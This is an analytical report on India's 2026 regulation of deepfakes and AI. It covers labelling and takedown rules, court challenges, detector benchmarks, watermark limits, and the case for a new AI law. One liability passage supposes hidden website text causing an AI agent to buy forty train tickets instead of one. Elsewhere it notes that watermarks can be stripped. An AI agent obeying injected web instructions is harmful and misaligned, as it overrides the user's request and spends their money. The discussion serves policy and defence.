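The argument for the change is that people seldom see a whole video. They forward the most striking half-minute, without the notice at the start. A continuous label would appear on every frame of the excerpt. It would also appear throughout AI-assisted advertisements and music videos that deceive nobody, which is a real drawback for the people who make them. The proposal concerns the visual display, so a notice at the start would still be enough for audio, including a cloned voice on the telephone.

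MeitY added the labelling proposal to a larger draft that it had published on 30 March. According to Deccan Herald's *MeitY proposes continuous label visibility on full duration of AI-generated content*, the larger draft would extend government oversight to independent news creators and oblige platforms to comply with the ministry's advisories. In its notice, *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), MeitY set a deadline of 14 April for comments. It had moved the deadline to late April by the time it added the labelling proposal, and later extended it to 7 May. MeitY promised in the notice not to disclose the comments to anyone at any stage, which lets companies speak frankly but keeps the public from seeing who asked for what.

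MeitY does not appear to have notified the labelling change by early December 2026, so the standard is still "prominent visibility". It may notify the clause on advisories first, since an official said in August that the ministry might notify that clause separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The clause could matter more for AI than the labels do. Once it is in force, a platform that ignored an advisory like the one of March 2024 would risk legal action for that alone, and MeitY could create new duties without amending the rules each time.

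### Orders from the High Courts

The amendments regulate companies. They let the person in a deepfake complain to a platform, but they do not give anyone a legal right over their own face or voice, or a new claim against whoever made the fake. People who want that protection have to go to court, where judges were already granting it to actors before the rules existed.

Two such orders followed in 2026. The Delhi High Court made one in April for Allu Arjun, a star of Telugu-language films, and the Bombay High Court made one on 5 August about fakes of Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister. A judge can take steps that a complaints desk cannot, such as forbidding named people to make further fakes or ordering a platform to identify an anonymous uploader. A removal order also starts the three-hour deadline and triggers the duty to search for exact copies.

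High Court litigation is a practical remedy for film stars and cabinet ministers, but a schoolteacher whose former partner has posted a fake intimate video is far more likely to depend on the platform acting on a complaint under the two-hour rule.

In a public-interest case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court went beyond individual fakes and directed the social network X to join Sahyog, the central government's online portal for sending removal orders to platforms. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported that X asked the court on 14 August to modify the direction. X's resistance is part of a wider argument about who should be able to order removals, and how quickly.

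### The dispute over three-hour removal

Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* called a 36-hour limit for removing deepfakes "close to meaningless", because most of the harm comes early and people have copied and re-uploaded a video long before the deadline. Officials have given the same reason for faster removal. A fake that appears on the evening before an election does its damage within 36 hours, and by then the victim of a fake intimate video has probably lost control of it.

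Pramod Kumar Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) reported free-speech advocates' concern that platforms under that pressure would rely more on automated systems and remove parody, satire and political commentary along with the deepfakes. Three hours leave little time for a person to look at a post, find out its context and ask a lawyer whether the order is sound. Small platforms would have the most trouble, since few can afford to have staff who understand Indian law available at all hours.

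The objection is stronger than it first looks, because the clearest cases for fast removal mostly do not need the three-hour rule. Victims of fake intimate videos and impersonation can already use the two-hour complaint process. The three-hour rule speeds up orders on everything else, including posts that are awkward for the government. But a fabricated video of a riot may not show anyone who could complain of impersonation, and an official notice may then be the only quick way to have it removed. MeitY could have set a short deadline for such cases and kept a longer one for ordinary disputes about what people may say.

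Users are in a worse position than platforms because the rules do not require anyone to tell them that an officer has ordered the removal of their post. Ashwine Kumar Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (2026) reported in August that officials were using section 79 of the IT Act to make platforms take down posts with little transparency or legal recourse. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) covers an October High Court ruling that natural justice requires notice to the affected users. Notice would let people contest a removal afterwards, but a post about that day's news would have lost most of its readers by the time anyone restored it.

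In the parliamentary reply of 6 August, Prasada defended the shorter deadlines, the labels and the traceable metadata as a response to the harm from synthetic content. The government also said that changes to how officers order removals, which took effect on 15 November 2025, would make removal transparent, proportionate and accountable. Written authorisation and senior rank make careless orders less likely, but these checks are internal to the government, and the person who wrote the post has no part in them.

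The comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani have challenged both Sahyog and the removal rule in petitions to the Bombay High Court, according to Bar & Bench's *Kunal Kamra and Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani move Bombay High Court*. They argue that "thousands of individual officers" can now order removals while avoiding section 69A of the IT Act, the provision written for blocking content. Section 69A's safeguards include notice to the person who made the content, according to Free Press Journal's *Kunal Kamra And Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay HC*. If officials can get the same result through section 79 without those safeguards, they have little reason to use the slower procedure.

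The petitions challenge the November 2025 version of the rule, which still allowed 36 hours, and focus more on the procedure than the speed. But the three-hour limit is in the same clause, so it could also be lost if the court struck down the whole clause.

No decision is near. In July the government had still not filed its reply, and the Bombay High Court gave it until the 29th (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). The government then asked the Supreme Court to take over four cases about Sahyog from the Bombay and Karnataka High Courts, and the Supreme Court stayed all four (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's and Jagtiani's petitions without setting a new date.

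## How well labels and detectors work against deepfakes

The February rules require companies to label synthetic content, embed metadata in it and check what users upload, all of which depend on technology. Vaishnaw expects to rely on the same technology for the planned regulation. On 8 October 2026 he argued that legislation alone could not govern AI and said "we have to bring a techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

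The main tools are signed metadata, invisible watermarks and detectors. Metadata and watermarks mark a file when someone creates it, while detectors look for traces of AI in files that may have no mark.

### Signed metadata

The best-known standard for signed metadata is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). With an image generator it works roughly like this:

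1. The generator makes a picture and writes a short record of its origin, such as the name of the tool and the date.
2. The software computes a hash of the picture, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the file.
4. A platform that receives the file checks the signature against the company's public certificate and computes the hash again. If both match, this company's tool produced the picture and nobody has changed it since.

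The record is easy to remove, even though forging its signature without the key is practically impossible. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many apps discard metadata when they compress an upload. A platform then can't distinguish the picture from one that never had a record, so missing metadata doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake.

The signature also shows only where a file came from, so a genuine photograph of an old flood still passes every check when someone posts it as yesterday's.

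### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID adds an imperceptible signal to whatever the generator makes. In a simple version for images, the company picks a secret pattern, and its software makes thousands of pixels very slightly lighter or darker to match. A checker with the pattern then measures how well the pixels fit it. One pixel could match by chance, but thousands of matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

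This watermark can survive a screenshot and, because it is spread across the whole picture, some cropping and compression. Heavy editing weakens it, and redrawing the picture with a second AI model may erase it. Engineers can make the watermark stronger, but at some point it starts to spoil the picture.

A checker normally recognises only one company's watermark, so a social network would need access to the checkers of every major generator. If the companies made those checkers public, forgers could use them to test whether they had removed enough of a watermark to avoid detection.

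Metadata and watermarks help only when the generator adds them. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, point out that both depend on voluntary adoption and do nothing about unmarked fakes already in circulation. India's February rules partly address the reliance on voluntary adoption. But anyone running an open-weight video model at home can usually delete the watermarking code, and people who intend to deceive have the most reason to do so.

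### How detectors do on recent fakes

Detectors work without the cooperation of the company behind the generator. Developers collect real and fake examples, train a neural network to score them, and flag everything that scores above a chosen threshold. The network learns whatever separates the two groups, perhaps an odd texture in the skin or a mismatch between lips and sound. Different generators leave different traces, so a detector that works well on one may fail on another.

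Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing has an AUROC of 50%.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 2,420 clips generated by seven recent video models and 271 real ones. Each clip shows one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, the format of many political fakes. All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. One of them scored 94.3% on a newer collection of face manipulations but 49.8% on the *DF26* clips, where the best detector scored only 69.7%. Another scored 13.6% on clips from the Grok Imagine generator, so it usually rated the fakes as more real than the real videos.

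Old training data explains much of this. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, although none of its training clips came from Veo. Its score on another generator, Kling, stayed at about 70%. Retraining on clips from a different generator, LTX, lowered its average score. Newer data can help, but developers cannot easily tell in advance which data will help with which fakes.

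The same researchers showed short, silent clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real videos. They called a clip fake more than twice as often when it was fake as when it was real, so the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result. The subtitle is accurate for clips that LTX made by animating a frame from a real video, because volunteers called 25.2% of those fake, about the same as the 24% of real videos they called fake. Three of the detectors scored around 80% or better on the same clips, so they were picking up traces the volunteers missed.

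Fakes on social media are often harder to detect than laboratory clips, because people have compressed, cropped and reposted them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an evaluation in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUROC on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, enough to bring even an excellent detector close to guessing. No commercial system in the evaluation reached 90% accuracy. A survey, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), reports a smaller drop for one image detector, from around 99% on controlled collections to 80–81% on fakes from the internet.

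Some commercial detectors now do far better on speech. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, tested their own company's detector on 5.6 million recordings from ten public collections. In one collection it missed 302 of 542,086 fakes and wrongly flagged 219 of 138,688 real recordings (0.16%). Accuracy stayed above 99% when the recordings had gone through the kinds of compression that phone networks and WhatsApp use. The test sets are public, which makes these figures more useful than a vendor's usual claims. But Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledge that an audio test like this does not measure how well the detector resists an attacker who adapts to it, for instance by altering a fake until it passes.

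### Indian languages and faces

Speech detectors have often failed on Indian languages. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Sharma and colleagues of two standard detectors. In most of the Indian languages, their equal error rates were above 50%, the rate that guessing would give, compared with less than 1% on a common benchmark. The equal error rate is the share of mistakes a detector makes when its threshold is set so that it misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real recordings.

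Unfamiliar voice generators could have caused some of those errors, but language matters too. *SpeechFake* (2025) reports that detectors trained on every generation method in the test, but only on English and Chinese speech, did noticeably worse on other languages, particularly French and Hindi. Training for longer and starting from a network already trained on speech in many languages both reduced the gap.

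In *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on speech from neural audio codecs, programs that compress and rebuild speech and are built into many recent voice generators. They made the fakes by passing real recordings in 12 Indian languages through several codecs. A standard detector trained on English fakes was 94.2% accurate on English but only 48% accurate on the Indian recordings. The same design reached 90.6% after training on Indian data, and the researchers' own detector, SATYAM, reached 98.3%.

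That is good evidence for building Indian datasets but weaker evidence about fraud, because the fakes recreated things people had really said, while a scammer would have a cloned voice say something new.

Neural Defend's detector also caught nearly all the fake speech in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. But the collection Selvarajan and colleagues used for those languages contains no real speech, so they could not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every recording would have caught all the fakes too.

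Results for Indian faces are mixed. In *TalkingHeadBench*, a 2025 test on fake talking heads, detectors were about as accurate on faces that software classed as Indian (87.2%) as on white faces (87.6%), and less accurate on African American ones (81.6%). Dubey and Tyagi (2025), in *Are Detectors Fair to Indian IP-AIGC?*, gave two detectors extra training on Indian faces. One improved from 73.9% to 94.4% AUROC on a Hindi deepfake collection. But the extra training made both detectors worse on pictures that Gemini and ChatGPT had edited to show the same Indian person in new clothes or surroundings. On those pictures, the other detector dropped from 92.3% to 56.3%.

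The study is small, with 535 fakes in that test, but Dubey and Tyagi offer the plausible explanation that the extra training made the detectors better at recognising the generators used for the Indian training data and worse at recognising others. A project that collects Indian faces but uses old fakes could therefore make a detector worse at catching fakes from the tools people actually use.

*BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026), a newer benchmark, includes recordings of nearly 500 people speaking English, German, Italian, French and Spanish, but no Indian language. In its tests, detectors did substantially worse when a fake video kept its authentic soundtrack, as face-swaps normally do.

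### One million uploads

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a detector. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 systems on 100 images, of which 79 were fake, and noted that a program that called every image fake would be 79% accurate. On social networks, most uploads are probably real. If 1% of them are fake, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a large network receives one million uploads, of which 1% are fake, and that its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real items.

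| | Fake | Real | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uploads | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |

Only about 15% of the flagged items are fake, so if the network removed everything the detector flagged, most of the posts it took down would be real. People could check the flagged items first, but at one minute each that would take 975 hours.

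Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more fakes. If it still caught 90% of the fakes, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% for most flagged items to be fake. Neural Defend's detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.42% on a collection of speech in 13 languages. At that rate, the network would flag about 4,200 real items, and roughly two-thirds of everything it flagged would be fake. That is a large improvement, but the detector would still make far too many mistakes for automatic removal.

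A perfect detector could identify every AI-made video but not which ones to remove, because most are lawful and need only a label. The 9,000 fakes in the example would include advertisements, dubbed lectures and jokes. Deciding which of them unlawfully deceive people requires knowing who is in each video, what they really said and how viewers are likely to interpret it.

Automatic labelling does less damage than removal, but it can still discredit genuine footage. If a network puts an "AI-generated" label on real footage of police beating a protester, the police can cite the label to dismiss it. A network that follows the February rules strictly might well mislabel footage this way, since it must label whatever its checks flag as synthetic.

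The same detector is much more useful for sorting complaints. Suppose users complain about 1,000 videos and half of them are fake. The detector flags 450 fakes and 25 real videos, so about 95% of the flagged videos are fake. A moderator with a two-hour deadline could reasonably look at those first.

### What India is funding

Only three of the 13 responsible-AI projects approved by the Indian government appear to be about deepfakes, although Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) reported in July that all 13 were for deepfake detection. All 13 come under the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that funds computing power, Indian models, skills and safety research.

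The first eight projects deal with topics such as AI bias, privacy and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), according to the government magazine New India Samachar (2026). The government invited a second round of proposals in December 2024 and received more than 400. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) named the five winners. One concerns gender bias in AI models for agriculture and another tests the security of generative AI. The other three are led by Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs):

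- Saakshya, from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, combines several AI agents that can retrieve outside information to help them judge a suspected deepfake.
- AI Vishleshak, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh, covers audio-visual deepfakes and forged handwritten signatures.
- A project at IIT Kharagpur aims to detect fake voices in real time, which would be useful during a scam phone call.

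According to its project title, AI Vishleshak aims for "adversarial robustness" (resistance to people who try to fool the detector), explanations for its verdicts, and good performance on unfamiliar material. These aims are sensible because they address weak points of existing detectors, and explanations would help a forensic service defend its findings in court.

The projects' progress is hard to judge. In March 2026, New India Samachar still listed additional projects on deepfake detection and watermarking as under evaluation. By August, the government was presenting Saakshya and AI Vishleshak as detection tools it had introduced, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The government does not appear to have published accuracy figures for any of the three projects, so outsiders cannot compare them with commercial detectors or with SATYAM, whose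 developers released their data and code.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute could do that comparison. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes it as a hub whose partner universities, research bodies and companies take on projects under the Safe & Trusted part of the mission. Nadkarni explains in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that its job includes developing tools, standards and ways of evaluating AI that suit India. The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of deepfake detectors either.

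A public test of detectors in India's main languages, with false-alarm rates on real speech and video, would probably be more valuable than another detector. The February rules require platforms to use "reasonable" technical measures, but platforms and judges have no official benchmark for deciding which detectors are good enough.

### The case for imperfect tools

Labels, watermarks and detectors are useful even if they do not stop a determined forger, because many people who make misleading videos use a popular app and do not try to hide it. If the app adds signed metadata and a watermark, a social network can reliably label the video even after a screenshot or recompression, as long as the watermark survives. The network then needs its detector only for unmarked files. It can label marked files with few false alarms because a valid mark rarely appears by accident.

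Without detectors, people have to rely on their own judgement, and Shykula and colleagues' volunteers missed nearly half the fakes. A warning from a fairly good detector would give a viewer or moderator some information they could not get by looking. Such warnings would be most useful where a person makes the final decision and a mistake is easy to reverse.

The poor results on Indian languages are also partly due to a shortage of suitable training data, and the government can pay for more. Girish and colleagues' standard detector went from useless to fairly good without any change in its design. Dubey and Tyagi's results are a reason to keep adding fakes from new generators to the training data. That cost would recur every year, but the government can afford it more easily than a small Indian platform can.

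Signed metadata may be most valuable for verifying genuine material. If an election commission signed all its videos, broadcasters and platforms could confirm a real announcement about polling hours within seconds. They could then treat an unsigned announcement with suspicion, regardless of a detector's result.

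## How the ministry came to favour a new AI law in 2026

When the deepfake rules took effect on 20 February 2026, Vaishnaw was still presenting existing law, backed by labels and watermarks, as India's way of handling the risks of AI. Less than five months later, the ministry was planning to start drafting new AI regulation.

### From February to July

The India AI Impact Summit, an international conference in New Delhi, held its closing press briefing on the day the rules took effect. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), Vaishnaw told reporters that "what is illegal in the physical world is also illegal online" and that three countries wanted frameworks like India's. The first remark matched the guidelines, which had argued that existing law already covers many harmful uses of AI. He also said he had "not found anyone who has opposed" watermarking and labelling, although a trade body for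 online companies had called the draft rules "unimplementable".

The promises companies made at the summit were voluntary too. They covered publishing information on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

That committee of Parliament presented its report on 30 March. It recommended exploring a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. The Indian law firm Khaitan & Co overstated this in its *Global AI Brief* (2026), under a heading about a panel that "Calls for Comprehensive AI Law". The committee also urged the government to speed up draft AI amendments to the IT Rules. These were apparently the amendments that had taken effect in February,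 so that part of the report was already out of date.

On 13 April MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a ten-member body that coordinates AI policy across the government. The founding memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), lists studying "regulatory gaps, and need for legal amendments" among the group's tasks. That wording covers changes to existing laws and does not mention a new one. MeitY also told the parliamentary committee that it had set up an earlier coordination committee with a similar task in April 2024, to review the law on AI and recommend amendments or new regulations. The new group's mandate is therefore weak evidence that the ministry had already decided on a law.

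Vaishnaw chairs the group, although the AI Governance Guidelines had recommended the principal scientific adviser, who is instead an ordinary member. The group also departs from the guidelines in having no members from sector regulators such as the RBI and SEBI, which Nadkarni says has raised questions about how complete the arrangement is. Having the minister as chair makes the group's conclusions more likely to become bills, but those bills may fit badly with what the RBI already requires of banks.

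The word "Economic" in the group's name reflects its second job, which is to align the use of AI with conditions in the labour market. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* explains that the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy, had asked for a body to do this. The group will therefore sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", partly according to how well workers could adjust. The memorandum gives it no power to stop a company from deploying AI for a use it has marked "defer".

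A Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group on regulation and other matters, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Krishnan chairs the committee as MeitY's top civil servant. Its members include three industry associations and Balaraman Ravindran, who had led the earlier committee that found a separate law unnecessary.

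Officials began to discuss broader regulation within weeks. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported on 29 April that senior officials expected the group to push for a "unified legal framework". The framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models and chatbots, and would provide for regulatory sandboxes. One official said AI posed "a different set of challenges" from those that the rules for internet companies address. The officials were anonymous, and a "legal framework" does not necessarily mean a new Act.

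Vaishnaw was more definite in a June interview with a news agency. He said "there is a requirement for a new law" because AI belongs to a very different world from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). The ministry was already discussing the matter with industry.

Krishnan followed on 3 July, saying, "Now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Asked for a timetable, he replied that civil servants could prepare a draft but could not say when a law would come out. Nadkarni reports that on 9 July he added that MeitY would open discussions with different groups and begin drafting AI regulation.

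The government was more guarded in a written reply to Parliament later that month. It said that it was still consulting and that any new law would go through the usual legislative process if one became necessary, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function*. That condition matters because a written reply commits the government more formally than remarks to reporters do. MeitY favoured a law in July, but the government as a whole had not promised one.

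### Why the ministry changed its mind

Officials gave two main reasons in public. Vaishnaw cited the age of the IT Act, although Parliament rewrote its safe-harbour section in 2008. The Act was almost as old in December 2025, when the government told Parliament that existing laws were enough, so its age cannot explain why the position changed within six months.

Krishnan's reason fits the timing better. Rules under existing laws had dealt with the "initial concerns" about AI, but new threats might need a new law, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026). Krishnan did not name those threats in the remarks that Kumar and The Pioneer quote. Krishnan was speaking at a cybersecurity event and mentioned "AI and cybersecurity" together, so cyberattacks are a reasonable guess.

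Krishnan also denied that the ministry had reversed itself. He said that he and Vaishnaw had always planned to consider regulation "when the time is right", and that now "it appears that the time is getting right". This is partly fair, since the guidelines had left room for a law if the risks changed. But they had put amendments to existing laws first, and eight months later MeitY was already talking about separate legislation, although the IT Act had not changed.

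Commentators have inferred other motives. Nadkarni thinks the government is testing whether general technology laws can handle AI's particular risks, and suggests that a central law could bring order to the growing number of principles, committees, sector requirements and court rulings. exchange4media mentions a policy gap on bias and model accountability.

Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* cites a Business Standard report that ministry officials were comparing the IT Act and the guidelines with what a new law might need to cover. The topics included the liability of companies that develop advanced models, and questions of consent and ownership for the data that AI systems process. The Indian Express also listed agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. These subjects are under discussion, and the ministry may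 leave any of them out of a law.

MeitY may also have favoured a new law because the IT Rules were too limited, though this is only an inference. Between February and April, it had stretched those rules a long way to regulate video generators, order checks on uploads and propose making its own advisories compulsory. They cannot cover most of the topics in the press reports.

### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

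The written reply in July answered questions from Manish Tewari, a member of the Lok Sabha. He had asked whether chatbots and other generative AI systems count as intermediaries under the IT Act, which would make them eligible for safe harbour. He also asked whether the government would write separate rules to distinguish services that create content from services that host it.

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that it depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. That is probably a correct description of the law. The Act defines an intermediary, for any particular electronic record, as anyone who receives, stores or transmits that record on another person's behalf, or provides a service with respect to it. A company can therefore be an intermediary for only some of what it does.

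Consider an AI app that does three things:

- It stores a contract that a user has uploaded. The company is holding someone else's document, so it is very likely an intermediary.
- It translates the contract into Marathi. The words are new, but the content is still the user's, and either side could win.
- It answers the question "Is my landlord a criminal?" with an invented conviction. The company's model chose every word, and safe harbour protects only against liability for third parties' information.

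The company could argue that it wrote the third answer on the user's behalf, as a word processor prints whatever its owner types. The comparison is weak because the user didn't know what the answer would be or supply the false conviction.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, took a simpler view in early 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot gave its disputed answer about the prime minister. He called the answer "a direct violation of Rule 3(1)(b)" of the IT Rules, The Tribune reported. That rule sets duties for intermediaries, so Chandrasekhar was treating Google as an intermediary for text its own model had generated.

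The February duties bind only intermediaries, so the firms with the most control over a model's output may have the fewest duties under the IT Rules. Prasada's reply does not help a company determine whether it is an intermediary before a court decides.

### Who pays when a model causes harm

Suppose a clinic in Pune offers its paying patients a chatbot built on a foreign company's model. The chatbot tells one patient to double their dose of a blood thinner, and the patient ends up in hospital.

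The clinic is easier to pursue, because the patient can claim under the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 that it provided a deficient service. But the Act does not cover free services, so the patient probably could not use it if they had asked a free general-purpose chatbot the same question.

The developer is harder to hold liable. The 2019 Act makes manufacturers liable for defective products, but it defines a product as something in a gaseous, liquid or solid state, which does not clearly cover software. The patient could sue for negligence instead, but would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the injury. The developer holds most of the evidence, such as test results and records of earlier complaints, possibly outside India.

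The law ministry's Department of Legal Affairs recognised part of this problem. It told the parliamentary committee that many AI systems are "black boxes" whose decisions are hard to understand, challenge or audit, and that this raises serious concerns about legal accountability.

Parliament could address the problem with a statute that requires developers to keep records and disclose them to injured people, or one that presumes a developer was careless if it skipped a required test. MeitY cannot do either through the IT Rules, which do not affect how a court weighs evidence in a negligence case.

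The best argument for waiting is that courts have adapted negligence law to new technologies before, case by case, while a statute passed early might put the burden on the wrong party for years. But this approach works better where such cases are decided quickly, and it depends on injured people being able to afford to bring the first few. One executive quoted by Outlook Business wanted everyone involved to share liability, which sounds fair but leaves it unclear whom the patient in Pune should sue.

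The IT Act is also hard to apply to AI agents. One provision treats an electronic message as sent by a person if a system programmed by that person, or on their behalf, sent it automatically. This works for a shop's ordering software. But suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy one train ticket, and hidden text on a website causes the agent to buy forty. The user did not program the agent, the developer did not know about the purchase, and the seller acted in good faith. The provision was not written for such a case, and lawyers could argue either that the user sent the order or that they did not.

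### How far the rules can stretch an Act from 2000

MeitY has described the IT Act as technology-neutral. It told the parliamentary committee that the Act "does not distinguish between computer resources and computer resources that use AI". Prasada repeated the point in July, a few weeks after Vaishnaw had said that AI needed a new law because the Act was older than the technology. The two statements are compatible, because a ban on fraud by computer applies to fraud by AI but does not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

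Whether MeitY can add such an obligation itself depends on how broadly the IT Act is read. The Act lets the government make rules to carry out the Act's provisions, and section 79 makes safe harbour depend on "due diligence" and on following government guidelines. The argument for a broad reading is that Parliament chose flexible words because it could not foresee what intermediaries would do. The government must also put its rules before both houses of Parliament, which can change or cancel them.

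Indian courts accept this only within limits, and MeitY has already lost a case over it. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment to the IT Rules that would have let a government unit identify false online content about the government's business. The court found that the amendment went beyond the IT Act and breached constitutional rights.

The February deepfake rules are easier to defend because they concern content that passes through intermediaries. Labelling a video is recognisably a form of due diligence by the service that makes or shows it. A rule requiring a developer to check whether a new model can help users break into power stations would be much harder to defend, because it would have little to do with any particular user's content and the developer may not be an intermediary.

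The ministry has already faced this criticism over a product unrelated to AI models. In the summer of 2026 it sent notices to WhatsApp about a planned username feature because it feared impersonation, phishing and scams in which callers pose as police. Nadkarni writes that the episode led to questions about whether the government was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. The fear of scams was reasonable, but if the government wants the power to hold back a product, Parliament should give it that power openly and set conditions for its use.

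### Training on copyrighted work

Developers train language models by copying enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. India's Copyright Act, 1957 gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, with exceptions for "fair dealing" for listed purposes such as research, criticism and reporting current events. American "fair use" has no closed list of purposes, so developers have more room to argue that it covers training. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the Indian Act does not explicitly address AI training and that the courts would have to decide whether fair dealing covers it.

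The main case is ANI v OpenAI, which the news agency Asian News International (ANI) brought in the Delhi High Court over OpenAI's use of its reports. On 24 July 2026 the court refused ANI an interim order against OpenAI. According to Nadkarni, the court found at this preliminary stage that fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. It also found that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT's answers reproduced a substantial part of its reports.

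The ruling helps developers but does not settle the law. The interim order applies only until the trial, and the court can reach a different conclusion once it has heard all the evidence. ANI's strongest argument is probably that building a commercial chatbot does not belong on a list that includes research and criticism. The second finding depends on ANI's evidence, so another publisher with examples of near-verbatim answers could do better.

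A government committee has been working on a different solution. Its first paper, in December 2025, proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained but requiring them to pay royalties. The committee promised a second paper within two months but had still not prepared it by 4 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The July ruling makes the royalty plan harder to carry out without Parliament. If training is fair dealing, developers owe authors nothing unless Parliament amends the Copyright Act.

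MeitY would not normally propose that amendment, because the commerce ministry is responsible for copyright. Even a comprehensive new AI law could therefore leave the copyright question open.

### What kind of law

The ministry had not decided by the summer what form the new rules would take. Krishnan spoke of an "additional regulation or law", and Nadkarni noted that the type of instrument, its scope and its relationship with existing laws were all unknown. The parliamentary committee's report describes the Digital India Act, a long-promised law that would cover AI among other things, as still in preparation. The rules could take four main forms, which the government could combine.

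The best-known example of a broad AI law based on risk is the European Union's AI Act, which bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. It also sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The strongest argument for a law like this is that it puts duties on the people who can carry them out. Small Indian firms cannot each test a foreign model for dangerous abilities, but its developer can test it once for all of them. A broad Act could also cover police and welfare departments, which have no sector regulator.

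A law that lists high-risk uses requires legislators to decide in advance which uses are risky, and every firm with a listed use has to pay for compliance even if it would have harmed no one. The EU has found its own AI law difficult to implement. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone most of them until December 2027 because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. India has fewer people to write such standards and more small firms that would have to follow them.

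South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is broad but lighter, combining support for the industry with moderate duties. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label realistic fakes and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health and lending. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power have extra safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. India could copy this law quickly and at little cost to startups. But the maximum fine is too small to deter a large developer, so the law depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

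Parliament could pass a short Act limited to specific harms, such as fake intimate images, voice-cloning scams and chatbots that endanger children. It could define each offence precisely and give victims a claim against whoever made the fake, which the February rules don't do. Precise definitions would also help in court, because restrictions on privacy must be proportionate and a judge can test a specific ban much more easily than a general duty to be safe.

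A narrow Act can cover only the harms that somebody has already named. Most people discussing Indian AI policy in 2023 were worried about deepfakes, so an Act from that year would have had nothing about AI agents. Parliament could instead list dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and require developers to test for them. That would cover the risks that the guidelines handled worst, but the list would need regular updates.

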